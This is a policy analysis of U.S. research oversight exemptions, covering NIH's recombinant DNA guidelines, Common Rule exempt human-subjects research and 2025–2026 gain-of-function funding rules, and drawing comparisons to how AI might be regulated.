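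Fredrickson admits that NIH should have included a procedure for revising the guidelines, along with some discretion to make minor changes. NIH had avoided copying the formal methods of regulatory agencies because it feared they would make the guidelines harder to update. But the lack of a procedure made updates harder, because opponents of the research could attack every proposed change on procedural grounds, and many did.

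The National Environmental Policy Act, which 1a3orn and Tabarrok cite as a warning about AI regulation, gave those opponents another way to challenge the research. NIH issued its guidelines before finishing the environmental impact statement that the law seemed to require, because scientists were losing patience with the voluntary agreement from Asilomar and some towns were threatening to ban the research. In May 1977 two groups of plaintiffs sued. Friends of the Earth asked a court to stop all recombinant DNA research, and the other plaintiffs tried to stop a planned NIH experiment to measure the risk. In March 1978, after NIH had produced an impact statement of nearly 600 pages, most of it appendices, a judge refused to block the experiment.

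Congress also contributed to the delay. In 1977 and 1978, members introduced 12 bills to regulate the research, with proposals ranging from licensing to a complete moratorium. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and none reached a floor vote. But as long as Congress might still create a new regulator, NIH had reason to avoid looking lax.

The scientists caused some of the delay themselves. They had asked NIH to interpret the rules centrally because they didn't want committees at their universities second-guessing their experiments. NIH then had to approve every change to an ongoing project in advance, which greatly annoyed the scientists.

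The advisory committee started revising the rules in January 1977. Finishing the revision took two public hearings, two published drafts and a review by lawyers at NIH's parent department.

### How the exemption grew

The version of the rules that NIH issued in December 1978 exempted many experiments that scientists now considered harmless and lowered the containment levels for others. It also added the missing procedure for changing the rules. Anyone could propose a change, which had to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at least 30 days before the committee met. The committee would discuss the proposal and any comments in public, and the director of NIH would decide. The department added 14 members to the committee, six of whom were not biologists, and gave its secretary the director's power to appoint members.

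In January 1980 NIH lowered the physical containment requirements for some experiments with K-12. Many researchers who used the strain could now notify their institutional biosafety committee, the local body that checks a university's biological research, instead of sending NIH the details of their work. NIH relaxed the rules again that November. In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts from the guidelines, after representatives of the local committees wrote to ask for the exemption.

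According to Johnson, about 80% of recombinant DNA studies used K-12 as the host. Judging only by the choice of host, the exemption probably freed about four-fifths of the field from review. The true share would be higher if the other exempt hosts were popular, and lower if many K-12 experiments still needed review for other reasons.

Some scientists wanted to go further, and in April 1981 the biologists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code with no penalties. The advisory committee leaned toward this idea and published its own voluntary version in December. Susan Gottesman, who chaired the working group on the revision, proposed an alternative that kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and still required review of certain experiments. The committee chose Gottesman's version 17 to 3 in February 1982, and NIH adopted it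 that April.

This vote matters because a research exemption can also grow too large. The committee had already agreed that most experiments were harmless, and some of the people who had called for caution at Asilomar now wanted to abolish its powers. Even so, the committee kept a mandatory rule for the remaining experiments.

### What the caution cost

The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the advisory committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the committee delayed the research by two or three years at most. Walters doesn't explain how he reached this figure, and as a former member he had some reason to think well of the committee. But he also reports that by early 1979 Maxine Singer, one of the first scientists to urge caution, was complaining that NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly and that the committee was coming to resemble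 a "ponderous" regulatory agency.

Walters's estimate assumes that nothing else would have slowed the research without the guidelines, which may be wrong. Fredrickson feared that local rules would differ from place to place, and hearings were already under way in Cambridge, Ann Arbor, San Diego and New York. If several university towns had banned the work, a delay of two or three years under the guidelines might have been the better outcome. But the guidelines didn't immediately remove the threat of local rules, and some states and cities passed their own.

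An average delay also doesn't show who was harmed most. A two-year wait inconveniences an established professor who has other projects, but it can take up most of a junior researcher's contract.

In the preface to his memoir, Fredrickson writes that the Asilomar restrictions "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks." The rules assumed the work was dangerous, and they delayed the experiments scientists needed to show that it was safe. The experiment that survived the lawsuit was one of these. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into K-12 and tested whether the bacteria could pass on the infection. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus itself. A strict AI rule could likewise delay research on whether a type of model is dangerous, leaving the regulator without the evidence it needs to exempt that type.

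### Did the system work, or was the risk just small?

With hindsight, recombinant DNA research posed no unique danger. Perhaps NIH exempted it for that reason alone, and the hearings and committees made no difference. Walters gives some support for this, noting that several industrialised countries relaxed their rules at about the same time despite differences in their institutions. Britain, for instance, had begun with minimum rules that its advisory group developed case by case, while the Americans wrote a long code.

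But low risk can't explain why NIH loosened the rules when it did. Experts on infection already had good reasons to think E. coli K-12 was safe in 1976 and 1977, yet the rules barely changed. After NIH adopted a procedure for changing them, it took only two and a half years to exempt most of the field. Evidence kept accumulating during that time, so the procedure wasn't the only reason for the exemptions. Still, the earlier delay shows that an agency can know its rules are too strict and be unable to loosen them.

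Because the danger was small, the episode is much weaker evidence about false negatives, where dangerous research is exempted. If NIH had exempted something dangerous in 1981, we don't know whether the same procedure would have reversed the decision in time.

Openness is the most popular explanation for NIH's success. The committee met in public, and NIH published more than 4,000 pages of documents on the subject. Fredrickson believed that, as a result, even the fiercest critics could not complain that nobody had consulted them. Openness probably did make the later exemptions easier to defend. It is less clear that it prevented legislation, because scientists were also lobbying Congress at the time.

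Walters gives more weight to money. Most recombinant DNA research depended on federal grants in the 1970s, so researchers had a strong reason to obey guidelines that didn't have the full force of law. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA techniques without authorisation to treat two patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. NIH appointed a committee of its own employees, which found that Cline had broken the guidelines and the federal rules that protect human subjects. Fredrickson imposed penalties that affected Cline's existing grants and his ability to win new ones for the next three years.

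The case shows that NIH would punish a prominent scientist, even for work he did abroad. But NIH acted afterwards, so the punishment didn't protect the two patients. The threat also depends on the researcher needing a grant. Companies such as Genentech submitted their plans to the advisory committee voluntarily, and NIH had trouble promising to keep their commercial secrets. A government that tried to control frontier AI through research grants would have little influence over the companies that build most of it with their own money.

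One objection to relying on grants is that NIH was overseeing research it paid for. Officials at an agency that exists to fund research will worry more than most regulators about delaying it, so they are likely to be more willing to exempt projects, including some they shouldn't. The 1981 exemption came at the request of local committees based at the regulated institutions, which would count as regulatory capture under the broadest definitions.

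There is little sign that this conflict of interest led to a bad decision. NIH kept the rules strict for longer than most scientists wanted, it punished Cline, and its advisers rejected a voluntary code. But for much of that time outsiders, including Congress, the courts and an activist secretary of health, were also pressing for strict oversight. Walters thinks the arrangement worked reasonably well, but he sees good theoretical arguments for separating oversight from funding in future, and for having such committees report to a cabinet secretary or an independent agency.

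Handing decisions to local committees let the government exempt work without leaving it entirely unsupervised. It also lets universities be stricter than the government. According to the University of Alabama's *Project Registration* page, researchers must register recombinant DNA work even if it is exempt, and registration takes about four to six weeks. Kennesaw State University's *Classification Summary Page for NIH Guidelines* also requires registration of exempt experiments. Registration lets someone notice a project that a researcher has wrongly classified as exempt. These two examples don't show how common such requirements are.

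### The 2026 draft policy

The guidelines are still in force, with amendments, but NIH now proposes to replace them. It published a draft in August in its *Request for Comment* (2026), promising to extend oversight to all biohazards "while removing red tape for low-risk research." The draft would base oversight on hazards to human health rather than on the technique of making recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA, as the current guidelines do. The hazard could come from a modified organism, a natural pathogen, a toxin or a prion (a misfolded protein that can cause disease). The draft would cover all such laboratory research at any institution that receives NIH money, including projects that NIH doesn't fund. NIH has separate and much stricter restrictions on the most dangerous pathogen experiments.

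*Draft NIH Biosafety Policy*, a guide from the research compliance training company CITI Program, describes three levels of review. The riskiest work would need approval from both NIH and the local committee. The next level would need approval from the full local committee. Lower-risk work could go ahead after a delegated review, in which one or a few members decide for the committee. The current guidelines don't allow delegated review.

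The draft would loosen several rules for researchers, according to a table of changes that NIH (2026) published with it. Work with well-characterised cell lines and with many harmless modified organisms could go to delegated review. Local committees could lower the containment level for moderately dangerous organisms without NIH approval, which every such request now requires. The policy would no longer cover genetically modified plants. Microbiologists advising NIH had disagreed about plants, according to a summary of their meeting by NIH (2026). Some thought biosafety committees should not review plant research outside biomedicine, while others feared a gap in oversight where no Department of Agriculture permit applied.

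Other researchers would have more to do. The current guidelines don't cover research with unmodified pathogens of moderate risk, such as Salmonella. This work would be eligible for delegated review, so laboratories doing it would gain a light federal requirement. Accident reporting would also change. If a mouse in a low-containment experiment bit a student, the university would not have to tell NIH, but it would have to post the report on a public website, using a compulsory template.

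The draft could even bring back some review of K-12. The bacterium belongs to the lowest risk group, and the table lists genetically modified organisms from that group as eligible for delegated review, which implies that at least one committee member would have to approve the work. But the policy covers only research with a "known or potential risk to human health", and a university could reasonably decide that routine K-12 experiments have none. Whether they were reviewed would depend largely on how cautiously the university's lawyers read that phrase.

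ABSA International (2026), the main professional association for biosafety, had told NIH in March that it supported wider coverage but wanted a clear bottom tier, in which low-risk work would be exempt, need only registration, or go to a single reviewer. Its examples of low-risk work included putting simple marker genes into microbes. NIH's table puts similar work under delegated review, the most demanding of those three options.

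According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, the agency received more than 200 comments through six regional listening sessions and an online portal before it wrote the draft. Comments on the draft closed on 19 October 2026, and no final policy had appeared by early December. The new rules would take effect six months after publication, so researchers will work under the old guidelines until at least June 2027.

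## Exempt studies with human subjects in the United States

American universities also rely on local committees, called institutional review boards (IRBs), to oversee research on people. Researchers usually have to go through an IRB whether they want to test a drug on patients or give a questionnaire to students, and it can approve the study, demand changes or forbid it. Federal rules exempt many low-risk studies from most of this oversight. But many universities make researchers apply for the exemption and wait for an answer, and some interpret it more narrowly than the government does.

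### The Common Rule and its three tiers

The rules were a response to scandals. Between 1932 and 1972, the US Public Health Service tracked syphilis in hundreds of Black men in Alabama and withheld treatment from them, even after penicillin became the standard cure. At Willowbrook, a New York institution for mentally disabled children, researchers deliberately infected residents with hepatitis. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, two years after the press exposed the Alabama study, and made review boards a condition of many federal grants.

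The current rules date from 1991, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and 15 other federal departments and agencies adopted the same text, which is why people call it the Common Rule. It applies to research that these agencies conduct or support. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), the text barely changed until a major revision in 2017. Institutions had to comply with the revised text, known as the 2018 Common Rule, from January 2019.

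The Common Rule has three tiers. Under full review, the whole board meets to discuss a study and vote on it. Under expedited review, the chair or another experienced member decides alone. Expedited review is for certain kinds of minimal-risk research, which means research with no more risk of harm or discomfort than people encounter in daily life or in a routine medical examination. Exempt studies still count as human research, but most of the rule's requirements don't apply to them.

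A study is exempt only if it fits a listed category. One covers normal educational practices, such as comparing two ways of teaching fractions, if the research is unlikely to stop pupils from learning the required material. Another covers surveys and interviews if the researcher records the answers in a way that doesn't readily reveal who gave them. Surveys that identify people can also qualify if disclosing the answers would not expose them to legal trouble or damage their finances, job prospects or reputation.

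The 2017 revision added exempt categories for research on stored medical samples and personal data whose donors have given broad consent to future studies. A board must still carry out a "limited" review of these exempt studies to check the consent and, in some cases, the privacy arrangements.

### Who decides that a study is exempt

The Common Rule doesn't specify who decides whether a study is exempt. HHS's *Exempt Research Determination*, an official FAQ, confirms that the regulations don't require anyone but the researcher to be involved, as long as the decision is correct. HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the rule, nevertheless recommends that universities not let researchers decide alone, because researchers have a conflict of interest.

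The same page suggests a compromise. A university could write a checklist of yes-or-no questions for some exempt categories, and a researcher whose answers clearly pointed to an exemption could file the form and start work immediately, without waiting for a review. The university would still have a record to audit later.

Many institutions have treated OHRP's recommendation as a ban. The trade newsletter FDAnews (2009) reported the new advice under the headline "Investigators Can't Exempt Their Own Research Studies." The Department of Veterans Affairs told its researchers in *Guidance on Exempt Research Determination* (2014) that they had no authority to decide for themselves whether their research was exempt and must submit it to a board. The University of Arizona's *Exempt Research* (2020) reserves the decision for a designated board member. NIH's own scientists need a written decision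 from the agency's review-board office, according to NIH's *Guideline for Investigator Responsibilities When Conducting Exempt Research* (2026).

Applying for an exemption can take almost as much work as applying for approval. Researchers at Carthage College in Wisconsin fill in the standard application and argue that their study is exempt, according to the college's *IRB Overview of Exemption Categories*. Ohio State's *Exempt Research* page gives a typical decision time of around three weeks. A student with a 12-week term to design, run and write up a survey would spend a quarter of the term waiting. Ohio State also requires consent for exempt studies in which researchers interact with participants.

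Some universities narrow the exemption. SIUE's *Exempt Review Categories*, a page from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, quotes the federal conditions for surveys and then adds the university's own reading. The university requires the project to be "completely anonymous," while the federal text requires only that the researcher's records don't readily reveal people's identities. It also excludes any survey with "sensitive" questions, whereas the federal test is whether disclosure could reasonably harm people. A survey about religious belief might therefore meet the federal conditions but not the university's, if university staff considered religion a sensitive subject.

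These institutions aren't a representative sample, so they don't show how many universities do the same or how long the average researcher waits.

### Why universities add review

A university that lets researchers decide whether their own studies are exempt saves them time, but it has to answer to the government if one of them gets it wrong. HHS has the final say over whether a study it funds is exempt. A university that reviews every study avoids this risk, and the delay mostly hurts its researchers. University administrators therefore have an incentive to be too cautious, like an official who is blamed for disasters but not for delays.

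The possible penalties are severe. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died after inhaling a chemical in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. OHRP responded by suspending nearly all federally funded research on people there for several days. Because one failure can halt studies across a whole university, administrators have a strong reason to check everyone's work.

Universities also worry about lawsuits and accreditation. If a participant in an exempt study sued, the university's lawyers would rather show that an independent person had checked the study than that the researcher had completed a checklist. The main accrediting body, the Association for the Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs, expects its members not to let researchers decide whether their own studies are exempt. An accredited university that followed OHRP's checklist suggestion might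 therefore have to justify doing so to its accreditor.

*Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025), by a committee of the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, attributes heavy administrative workloads largely to efforts to manage financial, reputational and legal risks, as well as safety and ethics. It also says that universities sometimes create unnecessary work by going beyond federal requirements. It doesn't separate the effects of these concerns, and a university that fears a lawsuit may also want to protect its students.

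### The Michigan checklist

A federal inquiry into a hospital project in Michigan showed universities that granting an exemption could get them into trouble. Peter Pronovost, a doctor at Johns Hopkins, wanted to test whether a five-step checklist could reduce bloodstream infections from catheters in intensive care. According to Vida Foubister, writing for the Commonwealth Fund, a health foundation, the project covered 103 intensive care units, and Pronovost submitted it to the Hopkins board before it began. The board classified it as exempt. In 2006 Pronovost and his colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that infection rates had fallen by up to 66%.

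American Medical News (2008) reported that OHRP investigated the study after an anonymous complaint. In a letter to Hopkins, OHRP (2007) ruled that the study was not exempt and should have had a board's approval. OHRP considered both the patients and the hospital staff to be research subjects, and found that Hopkins had not ensured that informed consent rules were followed for either group.

Hopkins told Pronovost to suspend the project and began looking for other quality-improvement proposals that were seeking federal money. Researchers whose proposals had escaped review or been wrongly exempted would have to go to the board and could not apply for exempt status. This still didn't fully satisfy OHRP. Hopkins's new policy stated that evaluating an established programme to improve it was not human subjects research. OHRP replied that this "is not always true" but gave no example of when it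 was false.

According to Relias Media's *Here's how the Johns Hopkins and OHRP controversy unfolded*, the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande called the decision "bizarre and dangerous" in the New York Times, and OHRP answered that it had never stopped hospitals from using the checklist to treat patients. ECRI's *Michigan's Focus on ICU Patient Safety Achieves Success* (2008) supports OHRP on this point. The hospitals temporarily stopped some data collection and reporting, but the ruling did not affect their safety practices.

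OHRP also had a reasonable argument for requiring review. In a statement quoted in Relias Media's *OHRP action shuts down quality improvement research in Michigan*, it pointed out that the study's purpose was to learn whether the checklist reduced certain infections, which nobody had yet proved. A hospital that tests an unproven method on patients is doing research, even if the method seems obviously harmless.

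OHRP closed the case in February 2008. By then the hospitals were using the checklist only for patient care and sending Hopkins only de-identified data, so the project no longer counted as human subjects research. Hopkins had obtained its board's approval in January anyway. OHRP (2008) said this was unnecessary and that Hopkins wished "to go above and beyond the regulatory requirements." It added that the original study would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of informed consent.

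The Hopkins board therefore put the study one tier too low. Under expedited review, one board member would have read the plan, although the other participating hospitals would have needed approval too. Relias Media's *Fallout from controversial OHRP decision regarding IC may confuse PIs, IRBs* quotes Pronovost's objection that 40% of Michigan hospitals are rural and that requiring approval at each site raises a social justice problem.

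OHRP treated the wrongly granted exemption more harshly than the unnecessary review. The exemption led to findings of non-compliance, a suspended project and an audit, while the review drew a polite remark. The Hospitalist's *SHM to Challenge OHRP's Checklist Ruling* (2008) reported that hospital doctors feared the ruling would discourage similar studies across the country. That was only a prediction, but any administrator who followed the case had a good reason to send the next doubtful study to the board.

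### One study, 43 decisions

Boards' caution is harder to live with because it varies from one board to another. Lee Green and colleagues tested this more or less by accident when they needed approval to run the same observational study at 43 Veterans Affairs clinics. They had designed the study to qualify for expedited review. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006) describes the results.

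| Decision on the same study | Sites |
|---|---|
| Exempt | 1 |
| Expedited review | 10 |
| Full review | 31 |
| Rejected as too risky | 1 |

Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. About three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, mostly to change the wording of consent forms, and only 12% required any change to the substance or procedures. Green and colleagues thought the single exemption was also a mistake, so boards applying the same rules erred by being both too strict and too lenient.

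This is only one study, it is more than 20 years old, and the researchers were reporting on boards that had given them a great deal of trouble. It also tested how boards chose between expedited and full review more than how they applied the exemption. But all the clinics belonged to the same federal department, so differences in regulations can't explain why 31 sites demanded full review and ten didn't.

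The 2018 Common Rule was meant to reduce this duplication by requiring most federally funded studies at several sites to use a single board. The National Academies found that some institutions are reluctant to rely on another institution's board, and some still conduct their own reviews. They also cite a 2023 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, as evidence that boards have applied the newer exemptions inconsistently.

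### What review may prevent

Studies that look harmless can hurt people. In the 1960s the sociologist Laud Humphreys observed men having sex in public toilets, traced some of them through their number plates and interviewed them at home under a pretext. Humphreys only watched people and asked questions, but his records could have led to arrests, divorces and lost jobs. A researcher who is keen to start a study could easily overlook such risks.

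An exemption can also become too loose without anyone changing its wording. The Common Rule doesn't cover research on stored data or samples if the researcher can't readily identify the people they came from. The Congressional Research Service notes that AI and other new technologies are making it easier to identify people from such material, so data and samples that were once anonymous may not stay that way. The 2018 version of the Common Rule requires regulators to re-examine what counts as identifiable within a year and at least every four years after that, which lets them tighten the boundary as well as loosen it.

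The harm that boards prevent is hard to measure. When a board makes a researcher remove a risky question, nobody finds out whether the question would have hurt anyone. Nearly every American university with federal research money has a board, so there is no obvious group of similar universities without one to compare them with. Counting injuries in exempt studies wouldn't settle the matter either, since a low number might mean the studies were harmless or that universities had filtered out the dangerous ones.

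More review does not always make research safer. A Hopkins board had approved the study in which Ellen Roche died. Green and colleagues reported that two boards insisted on changes that increased the risk to participants. The case for review is strongest for experiments that could injure people and for research on people who can't freely refuse. It is much weaker for an anonymous survey about study habits, where review means a definite three-week delay for a mostly speculative benefit.

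### The online tool that never arrived

In 2015 the government proposed that federal agencies build an online tool to make exemptions faster without relying on each researcher's unaided judgement. Researchers would answer questions about a study, and the tool would determine whether it was exempt. If the answers were accurate, the government would presume that the result was correct. This presumption mattered more than the software because it would have protected universities from rulings like the one Hopkins received.

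Many people who worked with review boards disliked the idea. *Unpacking the NPRM*, a blog post from PRIMR, an association of research-ethics professionals, described the tool as part of a shift towards giving boards fewer decisions, and questioned whether this would protect subjects better. One professional quoted in *Changes to Common Rule would change exemptions* said he often discussed consent and ethical principles with researchers even when their studies were exempt. He worried that with the tool they would "go off to a website, say, 'I'm exempt,' and then go away." His concern is fair, although a university could offer this advice without making everyone wait for permission.

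The final rule of 2017 left out both the tool and a proposal to exclude some quality-improvement projects from the Common Rule. That exclusion might have helped with cases like the Michigan checklist. Clark University's *Changes to Exempt Determination Process* explains that the final rule "did not specify or restrict" who could decide that a study was exempt. Universities could therefore still let researchers decide, but gained no protection if they did.

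NIH has an online questionnaire that helps researchers work out whether a study might be exempt. But NIH warns that it "should not be used as the sole determination of exemption," according to Advarra's *NIH Decision Tool Updated to Incorporate Revised Common Rule*. In 2025, the National Academies suggested another interactive tool, which would list the regulations that apply to a study based on answers to questions about it. The proposal doesn't include a promise that the government would stand by the result, so a cautious university would probably still want to check it.

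### Did the 2018 changes reduce the burden?

There is no good evidence that the 2018 changes reduced the burden on researchers, even though the changes exempted more kinds of research. The National Academies found that limited review increased boards' work by forcing them to create new forms and procedures. The Academies also found that the workload of some boards rose significantly amid the difficulties with single-board review.

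Official records don't reliably show the overall effect. Institutions should leave exempt studies out of the data they send to OHRP, but boards apply the new exemptions differently, so the figures may not be comparable. If a university sent newly exempt surveys through ordinary review, less research would appear to have become exempt.

*NASEM Calls for Simplified Federal Research Regulations and Policies* (2025), from FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, reports the widely quoted figure that researchers spend more than 40% of their federally funded research time on administrative and regulatory matters. The figure covers much more than human subjects review, so it can't show how much time researchers waste on administration for exempt studies or whether the 2018 changes saved any.

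Seger (2025) reports in *NASEM Releases Report on Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* that the National Academies committee worked on a fast track and published 53 options in September 2025. The committee generally advised matching requirements to risk, making agencies' rules more consistent and using technology to simplify compliance. It also encouraged universities to stay closer to federal requirements. It deliberately didn't rank its options, which leaves policymakers free to choose the easy ones.

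An earlier attempt to simplify the rules is a reason for low expectations. In 2016 the National Academies recommended a Research Policy Board, on which agencies and universities would work together on simplification. Congress ordered the White House budget office to set one up within a year, but the office never did, and the legal authority for the board expired in 2021. *Simplify Research Regulations*, published in Issues in Science and Technology after the 2025 report, acknowledges that few of the recommendations made over the years have taken effect.

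In January 2026, NIH stopped classifying basic experimental studies in humans as clinical trials, and in March it aligned its definition of an intervention with the Common Rule's, according to SRA International's *NIH Clinical Trial Reforms and the Evolving Research Transparency Landscape* (2026). These changes may save some researchers paperwork, but they don't affect who decides whether a study is exempt. The timing doesn't show that the National Academies report caused them.

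HHS is also planning to widen the exemptions again. It argues in a notice that clearer and more flexible rules would direct protection "toward high-risk activities" (quoted in Gill, 2026, *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*). Gill, a critic of the administration, sees the plan as a favour to private industry at the expense of vulnerable people. One reason for concern is that HHS also wants to redefine "undue influence," a change that researchers who run harmless surveys don't need. The definition matters for people such as prisoners and the very poor, who may find it hard to refuse.

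HHS had not published the text of the new exemptions by early October. In *The Trump administration plans to ease oversight of human research*, a Hebrew article on the Israeli science site Hayadan, Avi Blizovsky (2026) reports that HHS expects some studies to receive less oversight and acknowledges that institutions may apply the changes differently. The notice doesn't settle who would decide whether a study qualifies. If universities are still held responsible for every mistaken exemption, many will probably keep asking researchers to apply and wait, even if more categories become exempt.

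## Gain-of-function research rules, 2025 and 2026

Most recombinant DNA experiments and anonymous surveys are harmless, but some research on infectious diseases could kill many people if it went wrong. In gain-of-function research, scientists alter a microbe or toxin in ways that can make it cause worse disease, spread more easily or infect new species. They hope to learn how viruses might evolve, design vaccines and prepare for outbreaks, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP News, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota. The fear is that an altered virus could infect a laboratory worker and start a pandemic, or that somebody could use the published method to start one deliberately.

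For years critics said that the US government reviewed too little gain-of-function research. Officials also faced complaints that they restricted too much after NIH suspended dozens of projects in 2025, including tuberculosis studies that its own reviewers had reportedly judged safe.

### Four projects under the 2017 framework

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain gain-of-function experiments while it worked out how to oversee them. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published guidance in January 2017, and HHS followed with a review framework for research on enhanced pathogens that might cause a pandemic. An agency with such a review process could fund some of this work again (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

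The HHS group that carried out these reviews examined four projects in all, according to *Research Reviews*, a web page from ASPR, the department's office for emergency preparedness. An earlier version of the page, *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, shows that two of the four had already passed NIH's scientific peer review in 2013, before the funding pause interrupted them.

The total of four may be small only because few experiments met the definition. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO) noted that several incidents and projects had raised questions about HHS oversight, including research that made influenza spread more easily between mammals. GAO and a federal biosecurity board each recommended changes, which the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* groups under three headings: clearer criteria for which research needs review,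 more openness about the reviews, and oversight of privately funded work. If the criteria were unclear and the public couldn't see how officials applied them, outsiders had no good way to tell whether four was the right number.

OSTP published a replacement policy in May 2024. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's oversight as too weak, gave it an A minus. He told the New York Times that it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but he was disappointed that the public still wouldn't get detailed information about risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). Universities prepared to follow the policy from 6 May 2025.

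### How NIH suspended the projects

On 5 May 2025, one day before the 2024 policy would have taken effect, the White House issued Executive Order 14292. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) summarises the order's main instructions. OSTP had 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. It also had to tell agencies how to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in certain foreign countries, and how to suspend it in the United States at least until the new policy was ready.

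The order defined dangerous gain-of-function research as work that alters an infectious agent or toxin "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility." The work also had to seek or achieve at least one of seven listed outcomes, such as drug resistance, and be able to cause "significant societal consequences." The order left agencies to decide how serious a consequence had to be to qualify.

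Within two days, in its *Implementation Update* (2025) of 7 May, NIH dropped the 2024 policy, stopped accepting new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research and told researchers to look for such work in their existing projects. In a second *Implementation Update* (2025), of 18 June, NIH said it would terminate the foreign projects covered by the order and suspend all others that met the definition, and that it would not consider requests for exceptions. Researchers had until 30 June, 12 days later, to report any projects that NIH had missed.

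NIH's leaders asked staff at its National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases to list funded projects that might fit the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. The staff made a list, then removed projects that they judged not to fit. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, directed them to submit the full list for suspension. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a statement on X in which NIH confirmed these events. NIH said the staff had "inappropriately made an assessment" that the order reserved for the coming policy.

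Science, Nature and the Washington Post reported the numbers in July 2025. Treatment Action Group (2025), an activist research organisation that works on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, summarised them in a statement opposing the suspensions. NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, and Memoli had flagged another 172 to the White House for possible suspension, according to a letter Science obtained. The Washington Post found that Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers considered safe. Treatment Action Group itself counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards, more than the press had reported.

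### Was NIH right to suspend the full list?

NIH and its critics agree on the main events but disagree about whether the staff should have used their judgement. NIH had an argument for stopping them, because the staff worked for the institute whose projects were under suspicion, and a funding body has a conflict of interest when it decides which of its own grants are dangerous. People who thought four reviews were too few had a reason not to let the same agency's staff shorten the list.

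NIH's own notice weakens this argument. The June notice applied to projects "meeting the definition" of dangerous gain-of-function research, so someone had to decide which projects met it. By suspending every project that might meet it, NIH gave up the chance to spare the harmless ones. OSTP's policy supports Memoli's reading, since it describes the 2025 suspension as covering "potential" dangerous research, but OSTP didn't publish it until a year later.

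Treatment Action Group objected that most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used common techniques to find out how the bacterium resists antibiotics, survives treatment or evades the immune system. Some aimed to weaken the bacterium. All had passed peer review and complied with existing rules on biological hazards. The group also pointed out that tuberculosis kills about 1.3 million people a year, so delaying research on it does harm too. As an advocate for tuberculosis research, the group had an obvious interest in restoring the money, but others objected too. The American Society for Microbiology, now known as ASM, wrote to NIH's director on behalf of 40 organisations, calling the suspensions alarming and warning that they would hamper the development of treatments and diagnostics (ASM, 2025).

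The government made the suspensions depend on a document from OSTP, which missed its deadline of 2 September 2025 by more than ten months. Researchers had no way to request an exception in the meantime. The delay weakened the best defence of the suspensions, which was that they were temporary. A laboratory can often survive a four-month pause, and a pause of that length might be justified if it lets the government check a list of suspect projects properly.

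The delay also left a gap in the oversight of research that had not been suspended. In July 2025 the Congressional Research Service (2025) reported that it was unclear whether the older policies still applied to work that the 2024 policy would have covered. Universities therefore couldn't be sure which rules governed some potentially dangerous projects, while some apparently harmless ones were suspended.

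### The July 2026 definition

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, as well as for life sciences research that involves countries or institutions on a list of concern. Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it meets two conditions. The first is that it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of these outcomes:

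1. making a biological agent more harmful;
2. disrupting immunity to it, or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

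The second condition is that the research could have "significant negative societal consequences" for public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment. The policy gives the example of a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. It sets no minimum for deaths, damage or the probability of harm.

A separate category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that "could potentially result in" a listed outcome and could have the same serious consequences. Agencies may fund it only after an independent body has checked that it isn't the prohibited kind. The policy says that having "the potential" for an outcome means that relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood." If this explanation applies to the whole category, the definitions form a rough scale for research that could have serious consequences.

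| Chance of a listed outcome | Category | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Technically possible but highly unlikely | Neither | Allowed |
| Non-trivial | Potential dangerous gain-of-function | Allowed after independent review |
| Substantial, or the outcome is the aim or the result | Dangerous gain-of-function | Prohibited |

The scale is sensible, and its lowest step gives researchers some protection from reviewers who could see a potential disaster in any project. But it has no numerical threshold between "non-trivial" and "substantial," and that distinction determines whether a project goes to review or loses its funding.

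The new definition is also broader than the executive order's in some respects. It leaves out the order's opening requirement that the research make an agent more harmful or transmissible. The sixth outcome now includes animals and plants as well as people. The earlier policies relied on lists, but the new one covers any microbe or biological toxin that can harm a living organism. A general description like this can cover new dangers that a list would miss, but it is harder to apply because there is more room to argue about what it means.

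### A tuberculosis study under the definition

Treatment Action Group found that NIH had flagged 12 of the suspended tuberculosis awards under the outcome that covers drug resistance and evading detection. Such research is hard to classify. In a hypothetical but ordinary experiment, a laboratory switches off genes in the tuberculosis bacterium one at a time to find out which ones help it survive an antibiotic. A drug that blocked those genes might make the antibiotic work better.

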